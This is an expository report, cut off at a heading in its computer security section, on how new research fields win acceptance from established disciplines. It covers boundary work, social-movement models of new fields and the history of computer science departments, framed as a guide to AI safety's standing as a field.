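# How new research fields win or fail to win acceptance from established disciplines, and what this suggests about AI safety

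## Boundary work and how new fields form

A new research field begins as a group of people who share a problem that no university department is responsible for. They usually hold posts, publish and train students in other subjects. Some of these groups later gain their own departments, degrees and journals, as computer science did in the decades after the Second World War. Others remain marginal for decades or disappear. Much depends on the established disciplines, which control posts, degrees, journals and funding and can grant or refuse these to newcomers. Sociologists have described how newcomers and established disciplines deal with each other, and their work is now of practical interest to AI safety (research aimed at preventing harm from AI systems), whose standing as a science remains in dispute.

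People who count as scientists get money, jobs and authority that other people do not. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that officials and editors separate science from non-science every day. Education administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that pays for basic research, funds some physicists but no psychics. Journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific. By his figures, American taxpayers had provided about $1 billion for basic research in universities in the previous year. Courts and government hearings also called scientists as experts, and science teaching provided jobs at almost every school and university.

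Gieryn called the effort that goes into such decisions "boundary work". He defined it as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science (its methods, practitioners, values or stock of knowledge) in order to draw a social line that excludes some other activity. He was writing mainly about the line between science and everything else, but he expected disciplines and specialties competing within science to use the same rhetoric, and the term now covers those disputes too.

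### Gieryn's argument and his three cases

Philosophers and sociologists had long looked for the feature that sets science apart. Auguste Comte thought it was the use of reasoning and observation to establish laws. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, which means that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Robert Merton pointed to the social norms of scientists, such as organized skepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars had concluded that this search had failed, because each proposed feature either turned up in activities that nobody calls science or was missing from what scientists do. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice. He wrote that "science" is "no single thing". He found that scientists have several descriptions of it, most of them partly true, and choose whichever one helps in the dispute at hand.

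His main example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to scientists and the general public. British scientists then had few paid posts and poor laboratories, and Tyndall wanted the state and the universities to give them more. The main obstacles were the churches and the engineers. The churches had great authority over how people explained natural events. British governments asked the Anglican church to call national days of prayer against a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the country's prayers. The churches also had power over education. The Catholic Church in Ireland, for example, refused a request from laymen to teach physical science at its university. Engineers were an obstacle because many Britons believed that self-taught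 craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists, which left little reason to pay for research.

Tyndall described science differently depending on which of these rivals he had in mind.

| Point of contrast | Science as against religion | Science as against mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Observation and experiment, open to verification | Theory about unseen causes, beyond the observed facts |
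| Reason to value it | Practical usefulness to the nation | Culture and discipline of the mind, whatever its uses |
| Character of the people | Skeptical, free from emotion and old authority | Devoted to truth, indifferent to profit |

The two columns do not fit together well, but Gieryn explains why each suited its purpose. Usefulness was a good argument against clergymen but a dangerous one against engineers, because William Gladstone, Prime Minister for much of the period, often argued that private industrialists who invested in useful research would earn their money back and needed no public grant. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to admit a subject that trained the mind than one that made money. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty. Scientists do pursue both practical and theoretical ends, which are in tension, and Tyndall emphasized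 whichever served him. Gieryn calls this use of boundary work "expansion", in which scientists seek authority in territory that another group claims.

He adds that the campaign "seems to have improved the fortunes of science". By 1914 the British state was spending £2 million a year on civil scientific research, or 3.6 percent of its civil expenditure. But spending two decades after Tyndall's death is weak evidence about the effect of his speeches. Tyndall also lost at least one of these contests outright. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouse lighting from 1866, but resigned in protest in 1882 because the Board preferred its engineers' advice to his.

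The second case concerns people who wanted to be inside science and failed. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a trained person could judge character by feeling the bumps on a skull. In Edinburgh their leading advocate, George Combe, enjoyed a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the city's medical school, together with the philosopher William Hamilton, worked to take that reputation away. They fought over three issues:

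- **Religion.** Combe said that phrenology could settle religious and political questions. His opponents replied that a man with a quasi-religious mission could not judge evidence impartially.
- **Method.** Combe said that phrenology rested on experience like any other science. Hamilton tested the claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe then said that phrenology was an "estimative" science and that exact measurements did not bear on it.
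- **Judges.** Combe invited his audiences to check the claims for themselves, since the experts had already declared their contempt. Hamilton answered that only trained anatomists could assess a claim about the brain.

Combe failed to gain the positions and recognition that mattered to a career. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed phrenologists' work, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Gieryn calls this monopolization, in which one group keeps authority and resources to itself by labelling its rivals pseudoscientists or amateurs. Anatomists had much to lose because phrenologists claimed to have the only complete science of man, which cut across the existing division of labour between anatomists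 and moral philosophers.

The case of phrenology can't show whether the field lost because it was wrong, since the anatomists had both the better evidence and control of the lecture halls. However, physiological psychologists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, without accepting Combe, who had championed them, into the scientific community. This suggests that phrenologists were not rejected for their ideas alone.

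In the third case, scientists already had money and authority and wanted to keep control of them. Reagan administration officials believed that the Soviet Union was using American research to help build up its military. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked the presentation of about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued in a report on secrecy that universities produce basic knowledge, which differs from the technical know-how needed to build weapons. It attributed most of what the Soviets had obtained to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and very little to open scientific communication. It therefore recommended no restrictions on the great majority of university research.

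The same report also asked for more public money, and to support that request the panel stressed that American technology depends on basic research. The panel had drawn a sharp line between basic and applied science to keep the government out, but it blurred that line to ask for funding. Gieryn calls this the protection of autonomy. In February 1983 *Science* reported that the administration had begun a new review of how to control unclassified but sensitive papers, and Gieryn described the matter as far from decided.

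Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), examines further disputes, including those over cold fusion, organic farming and whether social science counts as science, which was argued in the United States Congress. He still finds no stable criteria that separate science from non-science. Members of a new field therefore cannot expect to gain admission by meeting a fixed standard, because the people who judge them may ask for hard data in one dispute and for deep theory in the next.

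### Hambrick and Chen's model of admission

Gieryn's cases explain what the parties to a boundary dispute say, but they are less useful for predicting which newcomers will get in. Hambrick and Chen, two professors of management, took up that question in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements* (2008). They observed that many people had written histories of single fields, but that scholars had generally not offered testable propositions about why those fields survived. They combined research on social movements with the sociology of science to build a model with three elements, which they call differentiation, mobilization and legitimacy building.

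Under this model, an academic field exists when many major universities give members of the research community posts and tenure, let them take part in tenure reviews and let them supervise graduate students. A community can do excellent work and still not meet this test, and a fashionable topic can fail it if the people who study it all hold posts as economists or psychologists. Some communities that fall short disappear, some continue for years without full recognition, and others lose their subject to an older field.

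The word "admittance" in the title expresses much of the argument. A would-be academic field usually asks its neighbours to admit it to an institution they run, whereas a political movement may hope to overthrow the people in power. Those neighbours sit on the field's hiring committees, referee its papers and vote on its members' tenure, so it has good reason to avoid open conflict with them.

**Differentiation** is the claim that the new field addresses problems that existing fields cannot or will not address. Hambrick and Chen propose that a community has better chances when this claim is convincing and the problems matter. Without it, a dean can reasonably ask why an existing department should not hire one more person to cover the topic. The claim is hard to make because existing disciplines already study most subjects. In *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013), the sociologist Jacobs quotes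 the social psychologist Stanley Milgram, who hoped in 1969 that no single discipline would put up "no trespassing" notices around a shared subject. Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif wrote in the same year that the topics of the social sciences overlap a great deal. Jacobs takes both remarks as signs that disciplines typically face overlap and possible turf wars, where others had seen wide gaps. If he is right, a group that calls a problem neglected will usually encounter researchers who believe they have been working on it for years.

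**Mobilization** is the gathering of people, money, meetings and journals behind the new field. Scattered researchers who agree with each other are not yet a community that a university could recognize. They need ways to meet and publish, and a supply of students. Circumstances beyond their control also matter, and the most important can be outside demand, which is a need for the field's knowledge or graduates from governments, firms, courts or accrediting bodies. Outside demand can bring money for new posts, so the newcomers don't have to take existing posts from others.

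**Legitimacy building** means winning the trust of the established disciplines, and Hambrick and Chen distinguish two ways to do it. In persuasion, newcomers use results and arguments to convince others that their problems are important and their work is sound. In emulation, they adopt the methods, standards and style of the disciplines that will judge them. Emulation helps because a referee who knows nothing about the subject can still recognize a well-designed study, but a community that closely resembles its neighbours weakens its claim to be different. A new field has to balance fitting in with being distinct, and the right balance probably changes as it grows.

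Hambrick and Chen derived their propositions from one field, strategic management, which studies how the leaders of a firm choose its overall direction. American business schools had long taught the subject as "business policy", mostly through case discussions and with little research behind it. In 1969 the association that accredits these schools began to require such a course. To stay accredited, a school then had to find someone to teach the subject, whatever its economists or psychologists thought of its scientific merit.

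The requirement created teaching posts, but the people who held them still had to produce research. In 1977 a group of them met at a conference in Pittsburgh and promoted the name "strategic management" and a program of systematic study. The *Strategic Management Journal* followed in 1980. Researchers borrowed theory from industrial economics and increasingly replaced descriptions of single companies with statistical studies of many, an example of what Hambrick and Chen call emulation.

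Strategic management had a distinct subject, energetic organizers, borrowed methods and guaranteed demand for its teaching, and we can't tell from one success which of these it needed. The order of events suggests that the teaching requirement mattered a good deal, since it came before most of the research. Few aspiring fields have an accrediting body that requires universities to hire their specialists. Hambrick and Chen belong to the field whose rise they explain, so they know its history well but may find its path to respectability more natural than an outsider would.

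### The dispute over their failed case

To show that admission can fail, Hambrick and Chen contrasted strategic management with the Social Issues in Management division of the Academy of Management, the main association of management scholars. Members of the division study the relations between business and society, including corporate responsibility. According to Hambrick and Chen, they sought the same recognition as strategic management but did not get it.

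Mitnick (2019), in *The Distinction of Fields*, disputes this reading. He finds errors in their assessment of the division and also objects to the model itself. He argues that it describes how a field condenses and then promotes itself, but can't be used to determine whether a field exists. For that, he uses the sociologist Richard Whitley's definition of a scientific field as a "reputational work organization", which is roughly a body of researchers who direct one another's work through the reputations they award. Mitnick extracts eleven features from Whitley's definition and discussion, and applies them to three candidates within the division: research on corporate social responsibility and performance, stakeholder theory, and the study of corporate political activity. He concludes that none of the three is technically a field.

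Mitnick's conclusion is less favourable to the division than one might expect from a critic of Hambrick and Chen. Both sides deny field status to the division, or at least to its main areas of research, but on different grounds. Hambrick and Chen look at what universities grant, while Mitnick looks at how researchers organize their work among themselves. The two tests could easily give different results, for example for a close-knit community with strict internal standards and almost no university posts. Hambrick and Chen's test is more useful for comparing histories, because posts and doctoral students leave records. But it treats the judgement of universities as final, which a rejected community would contest.

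Later evidence makes it even harder to call the division simply a failure. *The Sustainability and Popularity Paradoxes of SIM Scholarship* (SIM stands for social issues in management) reports that the division's core topics have spread throughout management research, and that scholars in other divisions now work on them regularly. Yet it also finds the division poorly connected to those scholars. The popularity of its subject did not make its members central. Something similar had happened in Edinburgh, where psychologists kept a few of Gall's ideas but had no place for Combe.

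### Intellectual movements, from inside and from outside

Hambrick and Chen explain how a community gains admission to the university. The slightly older *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) covers more cases, including new theories and methods whose supporters never ask for a department. It defines such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. If nobody objects to an idea, its supporters have no need to organize. Frickel and Gross also regard every such movement as political, in the sense that it seeks to change who receives attention, posts and money.

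They put forward four propositions about when these movements arise and succeed, each of which holds other things being equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when structural conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research funding and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits.
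4. Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of the people already working in the field.

Status matters because a break with the mainstream puts a career at risk, and a famous professor with tenure can take that risk more easily than a junior researcher can. Places of contact matter because researchers recruit largely in person, in laboratories and departments and at conferences and research retreats. A department that trains graduate students is especially valuable, since it can supply new members every year. Framing includes the story a movement tells about its origins and the kind of intellectual it invites people to become. A mathematician and a campaigner may join the same movement for different reasons, so its leaders have to find language that appeals to the people they most need.

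In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel argues that it is a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and good ideas are "necessary but insufficient". His example was the American debate over climate change, in which opponents of climate science organized early and blocked legislation despite the evidence against them. The example supports his point about politics better than his point about science, because those opponents did not persuade climate scientists to change their conclusions.

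*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) argues that Frickel and Gross offer a set of generalizations about helpful conditions rather than a "general theory". They insist that researchers must specify the mechanisms by which outside conditions shape a movement, but they give few worked examples of particular institutions and networks doing so. Their proposition about framing is also hard to test. An observer usually learns that a message fitted its audience's concerns by seeing that the audience accepted it, and in that case the proposition comes close to restating the result. The propositions about jobs and places of contact are easier to check, because a researcher can count both before knowing whether the movement succeeded.

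Frickel acknowledged in the interview that detailed case studies, on which most of this research relies, do not produce general knowledge. He wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and periods. He was interested in the possibility that new fields appear in waves. He noted that social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and that universities created a cluster of degree programs in the 1970s, including women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. He called this evidence far from comprehensive.

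A rival account of who starts new fields also draws on the programs of the 1970s. In *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, Arthur (2009) argues that many disciplines emerge when political and intellectual outsiders push for them through contentious collective action. She calls these efforts "new knowledge movements" and illustrates them with women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States. In the history of Asian American studies, for example, students at San Francisco State College went on strike for several months in 1968 and 1969 to demand, among other things, teaching about their own communities, and the college agreed to create a school of ethnic studies. Because the students put pressure on the administration, which controlled the budget, they did not have to convince historians or sociologists that the subject met their standards.

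Arthur and Frickel disagree about how far her theory contradicts Frickel and Gross's. Arthur presents it in contrast to theirs, while Frickel, in the 2014 interview, described it as an extension that gives more weight to social movements outside the university. Frickel and Gross's original article does leave some room for newcomers. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* points out that it mentions the women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted views did not match their own experience. The substantive disagreement is about movements that no eminent insider takes up. Frickel and Gross would expect such a movement to have trouble getting started, whereas Arthur expects that it can start anyway if enough people outside the faculty are willing to fight for it.

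Arthur's evidence has the same weakness as Hambrick and Chen's, because she develops her theory from fields that succeeded. She studied only two, through secondary sources. Both arose when American students were unusually well organized, so the outsiders' route may depend on a wave of protest that a new field cannot create for itself. That route may also bring a different kind of success, since an administration under pressure can grant a program but cannot make the older disciplines respect the research. A political origin gives a field's opponents an easy line of attack in the kind of boundary dispute Gieryn describes, much as Combe's religious ambitions did.

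### Three outcomes: absorption, separate field and marginal field

These theories are mostly about whether a new community succeeds. The histories of phrenology and of social issues in management suggest that a community's ideas can succeed or fail separately from the community itself.

**Absorption** happens when an existing discipline takes over a new field's questions and methods and the field loses its separate institutions. Its topics may then flourish, but a student who wants to work on them enrols in the older discipline, learns its standards and looks for a job under its name. The founders may see this as a victory or a defeat, depending on whether the discipline keeps the questions they cared about or only those that suit its existing methods.

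A **separate field** is a new community that gains lasting posts, venues and training programs of its own, so that it can appoint and train its own successors. It can still be on good terms with the older disciplines and use their methods. Strategic management, for example, became a separate field while borrowing heavily from economics.

A **marginal field** is a community that survives for decades with few academic posts, little money and limited recognition. Almost every field has few posts in its first ten years, as strategic management did. A small number of professors is therefore weak evidence that a recent field is marginal, but much stronger evidence if the field has existed for forty years.

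Not every field fits one of these descriptions exactly. The Social Issues in Management division has kept its own organization while other scholars have taken up its topics, so it falls somewhere between absorption and marginality. A field's position can also change, for instance when a government or an accrediting body suddenly needs its graduates. It therefore helps to assess academic posts, journals and doctoral training separately, and to date each assessment.

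## Computer science and its separation from mathematics and engineering

American universities acquired computers before they employed anyone whose subject was computing. A computing centre ran the machine for the whole campus, and mathematicians or engineers taught its users to program. Knuth, in *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science* (1972), traces much of this teaching to IBM, which gave universities about 100 computers during the 1950s on condition that they offer programming courses. Rather like the accreditation rule that later helped strategic management, the gift created teaching before there was much research to teach. Few people saw these courses as the start of a discipline. Knuth thought of programming as a hobby, though he had written two compilers while he was a graduate student in mathematics. Compilers translate programs into instructions a machine can carry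 out.

### From computing centre to department

Louis Fein, a computer consultant, was one of the few who expected more. Albert Bowker, the head of Stanford's statistics department, asked him to survey what universities were doing in computing and recommend a program for Stanford, which he did in *Study and Evaluation of the Status of University Programs...in Computers, Data-processing* (Fein, 1957). According to Knuth, Fein wanted a graduate school of computer science comparable to Harvard Business School. Such a school would presumably have had its own dean and budget and not needed mathematicians or engineers to approve each appointment. *The role of the university in computers, data processing, and related fields* (Fein, 1959) presented his ideas to a conference of computer specialists in San Francisco.

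Purdue University in Indiana opened the first American computer science department in October 1962, partly by accident. *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000* (Rice and Rosen, 2002) describes a committee on computing that had met since 1959 and proposed a centre with a graduate program. Meanwhile, Purdue's mathematicians were in serious conflict with their dean. In 1961 the university's president moved them into the School of Engineering, greatly increased their budget and renamed them the Division of Mathematical Sciences. The division's new head, Felix Haas, agreed with his superiors to split it into mathematics, statistics and computer sciences. Rice and Rosen, who both taught in the department for decades, do not know how far the committee's proposals influenced Haas, but they think the turmoil made it easier to create something new.

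The new department did not control its own doctorate. Mathematicians in the division felt that nobody should receive a PhD from it without mastering important parts of mathematics, so computer science students had to pass some of the same qualifying exams as mathematics students. This was tolerable for students of numerical analysis (methods for calculating approximate solutions) and of theory, who needed the mathematics anyway. Students of programming systems, such as compilers, had a much harder time. Most research in their area took place in industry, and they had no textbooks or standard journals from which anyone could set an exam. A number of promising students were put off the PhD altogether. Rice and Rosen's dates show how slowly the department gained control of its affairs:

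| What Purdue's computer scientists gained | Year | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|
| A department, with master's and doctoral programs | 1962 | 0 |
| First two PhD graduates, both supervised by numerical analysts | 1966 | 4 |
| Approval for their own bachelor's degree | 1967 | 5 |
| First PhD graduates in programming systems, and a separate budget | 1969 | 7 |
| A general-purpose computer of their own | 1978 | 16 |
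| Acceptance as a serious science by most of the university's faculty and administration | Late 1970s | About 17 |

Stanford set up its department more deliberately. George Forsythe joined the university in 1957 as a professor of mathematics. He and his colleague John Herriot wanted to hire people in programming and artificial intelligence, which mathematicians did not consider mathematics. With Bowker's support, Forsythe founded a computer science division inside the mathematics department in 1961, and it became a separate department in January 1965, eight years after Fein's report. Knuth counted 195 letters in Forsythe's correspondence for January and February 1964, 48 of them about recruiting faculty. Forsythe also sent his dean two letters as evidence that the University of Wisconsin was making a major effort in computer science, while other universities used Stanford as their example.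 He sat on the council of the American Mathematical Society from 1960 to 1963, so he was the kind of well-placed insider whom Frickel and Gross expect to lead a new movement.

These departments still needed to agree on what an undergraduate should learn. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, recommended a model degree called Curriculum 68. Samuel Conte, the first head of Purdue's department, sat on the committee, and Purdue was one of the universities that tested the curriculum. A mathematician would have recognized much of it. By Rice and Rosen's count, five of its sixteen courses were calculus, advanced calculus or linear algebra. It differed most clearly from Purdue's older computing option for mathematics students in having two courses on computer systems, where the older option had none.

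### What the neighbours thought was missing

Mathematicians doubted that computer science had enough intellectual depth. Forsythe wrote that to a modern mathematician "design seems to be a second-rate intellectual activity". He replied that in physics, a highly mathematical science, people who design good experiments win half the honours. Theorists answered the objection more directly by proving theorems. Mahoney writes in *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature* that by 1970 theoretical computer science had textbooks, a research agenda and its own heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, the journal that summarizes new mathematical publications.

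Engineers had a different complaint. They already designed the electronics, and could ask what a separate science would study apart from the machine. Many scientists and engineers at Purdue had met computing only through Fortran, an early programming language, and assumed that there was nothing more to the subject. Neither better theorems nor better machines would have done much to impress both the engineers and the mathematicians. Computer scientists therefore faced two groups of critics with different standards, much as Tyndall had with the churches and the engineers.

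### The 1967 letter to *Science*

In *Computer Science*, a short letter to the journal *Science*, Newell, Perlis and Simon (1967) tried to answer all the critics together. All three worked at Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Perlis headed the computer science department. They began from the rule "Wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science", and concluded that computer science is the study of computers, as botany is the study of plants. They then took up six objections.

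Some skeptics held that only natural phenomena can have a science, and that computers obey no fixed laws because people can make them however they want. Newell and colleagues replied that researchers were describing and explaining computers daily, and that the same rule would exclude the study of silicones from chemistry, superconductivity from physics and hybrid corn from zoology. These examples show that there can be a science of artificial things, but not that computers obey any laws of their own, which is what the skeptics doubted. Silicones, for instance, obey chemical laws that chemists already knew. Newell and colleagues could have given a better answer by citing Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No designer can build a machine that escapes this limit, although a mathematician could reply that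 the proof belongs to mathematics.

Another complaint was that "computer" had no clear definition and would change its meaning as technology developed. Newell and colleagues replied that astronomy did not originally include interstellar gases, nor physics radioactivity. Their reply holds, since no science began with a final definition of its subject. But the changes were still a problem for teachers. Rice and Rosen recall that Purdue's staff had hoped to settle on permanent introductory courses like those in physics, but never managed it because material went out of date within a few years.

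Some people accepted that there was a science but thought it was about algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for solving problems, and that computers only carried them out. Newell and colleagues replied that by "computers" they meant hardware together with its programs and algorithms. They also praised the insight of the ACM's founders, who had put "machinery" in its name. The broad definition is reasonable, but the name was weak support for their view. Two years earlier Forsythe, then the ACM's president, had asked members to replace "Computing Machinery" with "Computing and Information Sciences". By Knuth's figures, they voted 3,794 to 2,203 in favour, and the change failed only because it needed a two-thirds majority.

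The objection that most threatened computer science departments was that computers are instruments, like thermometers. Universities don't have thermometer departments, because people who use thermometers are studying heat or medicine. In a 1967 letter, Newell and colleagues answered that the computer was so new and complex that no existing science covered its behaviour, and that studying it led to further study of computers. This was partly a prediction at the time. Forsythe was less certain. In a 1970 memorandum, he thought that difficult applications such as robotics might move into other disciplines and that mathematicians might take over the core, an outcome this report calls absorption. However, he saw very little sign that mathematicians cared about the speed of algorithms, their use of storage or proofs that programs were correct. This lack of interest supports Newell and colleagues'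 answer better than anything in their letter, because it shows that an established discipline had left important problems alone.

A related objection was that the subject was a branch of electronics, mathematics or psychology. Newell and colleagues replied that phenomena define a science's focus, not its boundaries, and that the existence of biochemistry does not abolish biology or chemistry. They were right that overlap does not disqualify a field, and Jacobs's evidence of overlap among the social sciences supports them. But biochemists at some universities work in chemistry or biology departments, so the reply shows that computing could be a subject, not that it needed its own department.

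Finally, some critics assigned computers to engineering. Newell and colleagues answered that computers belong to both science and engineering, as electricity does, and that it would become clear over time how far specialists in analyzing computers should separate from specialists in building them. That question is still open. Their opening rule would permit a science of almost anything, including cars, so it is a better answer to people who called computer science impossible than to people who merely thought it unnecessary.

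### Algorithms, experiments and design

The letter did not settle how the field described itself. Newell and colleagues had tried to widen the description of computer science as the study of algorithms, but Knuth preferred it. In *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science*, a paper for a 1979 meeting in Soviet Uzbekistan, he said he had long believed computer science to be primarily the study of algorithms. This description suited mathematicians, who had used algorithms for centuries. In *Computer Science and Its Relation to Mathematics* (1974), which first appeared in a journal for mathematicians, Knuth had offered them a partnership in which both subjects would be respected disciplines with similar but different roles in education.

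Two of the letter's authors, Newell and Simon (1976), emphasised experiment. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, presented when they received the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour, they called computer science "an empirical discipline". They said that each new program is an experiment and that researchers learn the result by watching it run. Their main example was the hypothesis that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They stressed that the hypothesis could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle it. They compared it with the theory that cells are the building blocks of living things, which was also a broad qualitative claim when biologists first accepted it.

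These differences look like the flexible descriptions Gieryn found in Tyndall's lectures, but tactics explain only part of them. Newell and Simon were addressing fellow computer scientists, and said they had not come to plead for understanding from outsiders. They also noted that the nine earlier prize-winners had presented nine different views of the field. People who prove theorems about algorithms do different work from people who build chess programs, and each group described what it knew.

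In the 1980s the ACM and its counterpart for electrical engineers tried to produce a description that all of them could accept. The idea came out of a meeting of department heads in Utah in July 1984. A task force under Peter Denning began work the following spring, and its report appeared in January 1989. Three of its seven authors, including Denning, had taught at Purdue. Denning, Comer and colleagues (1989), in *Computing as a Discipline*, described three ways of working:

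- Theory comes from mathematics. A researcher defines the objects of study, proposes a theorem about them, tries to prove it and interprets the result.
- Abstraction comes from experimental science. A researcher forms a hypothesis, builds a model that makes a prediction, collects data and analyses them.
- Design comes from engineering. A researcher states what a system must do, specifies it, builds it and tests it.

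Denning and colleagues argued that theory, abstraction and design are so closely mixed in computing that it would be irrational to call any one of them fundamental. Good designers need theory to predict how a system will behave, and theorists use computers to check proofs. This view had a diplomatic advantage, because mathematicians, scientists and engineers could each find their own methods in it. But Denning and colleagues were mainly worried about students. They thought introductory courses gave the impression that computer science was just programming, and that this drove away the best students.

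### Defence money, students and jobs

While computer scientists argued about definitions, government agencies paid for much of their research. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, opened an office for information processing in the early 1960s under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science Research Review* (1966) credits an ARPA contract and gifts from the Mellon family with supporting the work of Newell, Perlis and Simon. Knuth acknowledged support from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation for his 1979 paper. An agency that wanted useful computers could support this research without deciding whether it was a science.

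Defence money probably did more for research at a few strong departments than for the creation of departments in general. Rice and Rosen explain Purdue's founding without mentioning it, and Knuth credits Stanford's department to Forsythe's persistence and a sympathetic administration. Demand from employers was more widespread. Purdue designed its master's degree to train people for industry. During the 1970s, oil companies, banks and aerospace firms began to hire computer scientists with doctorates, and almost every computer science department in the country had posts it could not fill.

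Students chose computer science because it led to jobs. At Purdue, about 80 to 100 freshmen a year chose it in the early 1970s, and more than 500 did so in the autumn of 1981. This popularity made the department hard to abolish, but it also badly damaged it. Teaching assistants in lower-level courses had 160 to 180 students each, and the university offered new posts but had no candidates to fill them. The department lost ten of its faculty in 1983 and 1984. By the end of the decade it had dropped from the national top ten to the high teens.

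The order of events at Purdue suggests that neither good research nor demand won computer scientists respect quickly. During the 1970s, their department was ranked above every other science department at the university, yet they still had to defend their value to colleagues who thought they taught Fortran. Most of those colleagues had changed their minds before enrollment surged in the early 1980s. But industry had been competing for graduates for years by then, so it isn't possible to say how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from the evident demand.

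### The dispute over tenure

Even a secure department has to send its tenure candidates to a university committee, which may include people from other subjects. These committees usually looked for journal articles. Theorists could provide them, because they traditionally expanded their conference papers into full articles. Researchers who built chips, networks or software often could not, because they published at conferences instead. They also spent years on systems that a chemist or historian would not know how to judge. In 1994 the National Academy Press published a report on these researchers' difficulties, and in August 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, approved advice for the committees.

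The Computing Research Association's memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, starts from an observation by Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Brooks had observed that any new fact about nature is a contribution, however small, but that anyone can make a new artefact. A researcher who builds something must therefore show that it improves on what came before, for example by solving a problem faster or doing something no earlier system could do.

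They used this to defend conferences and artefacts. A conference paper appeared in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five reviews rather than two or three. The best conferences were also generally more selective than the best journals, although their authors had less time to polish and page limits left them less room. An artefact deserved attention because colleagues could run it and see things that no article could describe. But the three authors did not want committees to reward popularity. Programmers at large companies write widely used software every day without adding a new idea, and many downloads do not prove that anyone uses a program.

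Their main recommendation was to rely on letters from people who know the work, including competitors, users and researchers in industry, whom some universities excluded. They admitted that such writers may be biased. They were in effect asking for computer scientists to be judged by other computer scientists. Mathematicians and chemists already had this privilege in practice, because committees understood and trusted their journals. In the 1960s, Purdue's computer science students took exams that mathematicians designed. By 1999, 37 years after Purdue's department opened, the field's leaders felt strong enough to ask universities to change the standards instead. Hambrick and Chen's idea of emulation fits Purdue's use of those exams much better than it fits the 1999 request.

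The memo had some effect. Florida State University's computer science department attached it to the tenure files it prepared for its dean. Ten years after the memo, *Research Evaluation for Computer Science* (Meyer and colleagues, 2009) credited it with reducing the use of unsuitable criteria in the United States. The paper reported that computer scientists in many other countries still had to explain their discipline repeatedly to hiring and promotion committees. It also argued that the memo was no longer enough in America, because it predated the wide use of citation databases.

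Computer scientists are still explaining how their work should be judged. In 2024 the Computing Research Association convened a new working group on hiring and tenure, which led to its *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025). The accompanying *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) adds datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) to the list of work that counts. It also recommends that universities treat computing researchers on joint projects as equal partners, not technicians. Some colleagues evidently still see them as technicians, six decades after Purdue opened its department.

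### Whether computing is a science

Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, recalled that his own department had chosen the name "computer science" and called this a mistake. He argued that people in the field make things, whether computers, algorithms or software, so it is an engineering discipline with an unusually abstract product. He did not mean to lower its standing. Denning, in a later column that begins *What is your profession?*, disagreed. He called the objection that the field studies man-made objects "a red herring", because computer scientists study information processes in nature as well as in machines, and they test hypotheses as other scientists do.

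Denning's argument is stronger than the 1967 reply about silicones and hybrid corn because it does not depend on the machine. But it also redefines the field, which Newell and colleagues had defined as the study of computers. A biologist who studies how cells process information may not agree that she is doing computer science. Brooks's argument fits people who build operating systems better than people who prove that a problem has no efficient solution. Denning and Brooks each describe a large part of the field accurately, and they disagree mostly about which part the field should be named after. Universities created posts and doctoral programs before this disagreement was settled.

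## Computer security, from defence funding and hackers to an academic field

Most academic research on computer security now takes place in computer science departments, but the armed forces were the first to ask for it. During the 1960s, time-sharing allowed several people to use one computer at once from separate terminals. This worried the US military more than universities, because some users of a military machine might have no clearance for the information on it, while students could do little harm by reading each other's files. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, called this the security problem in military terms and the privacy problem in civilian ones. Willis Ware was a senior computer scientist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the government.

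### Two reports for the Pentagon

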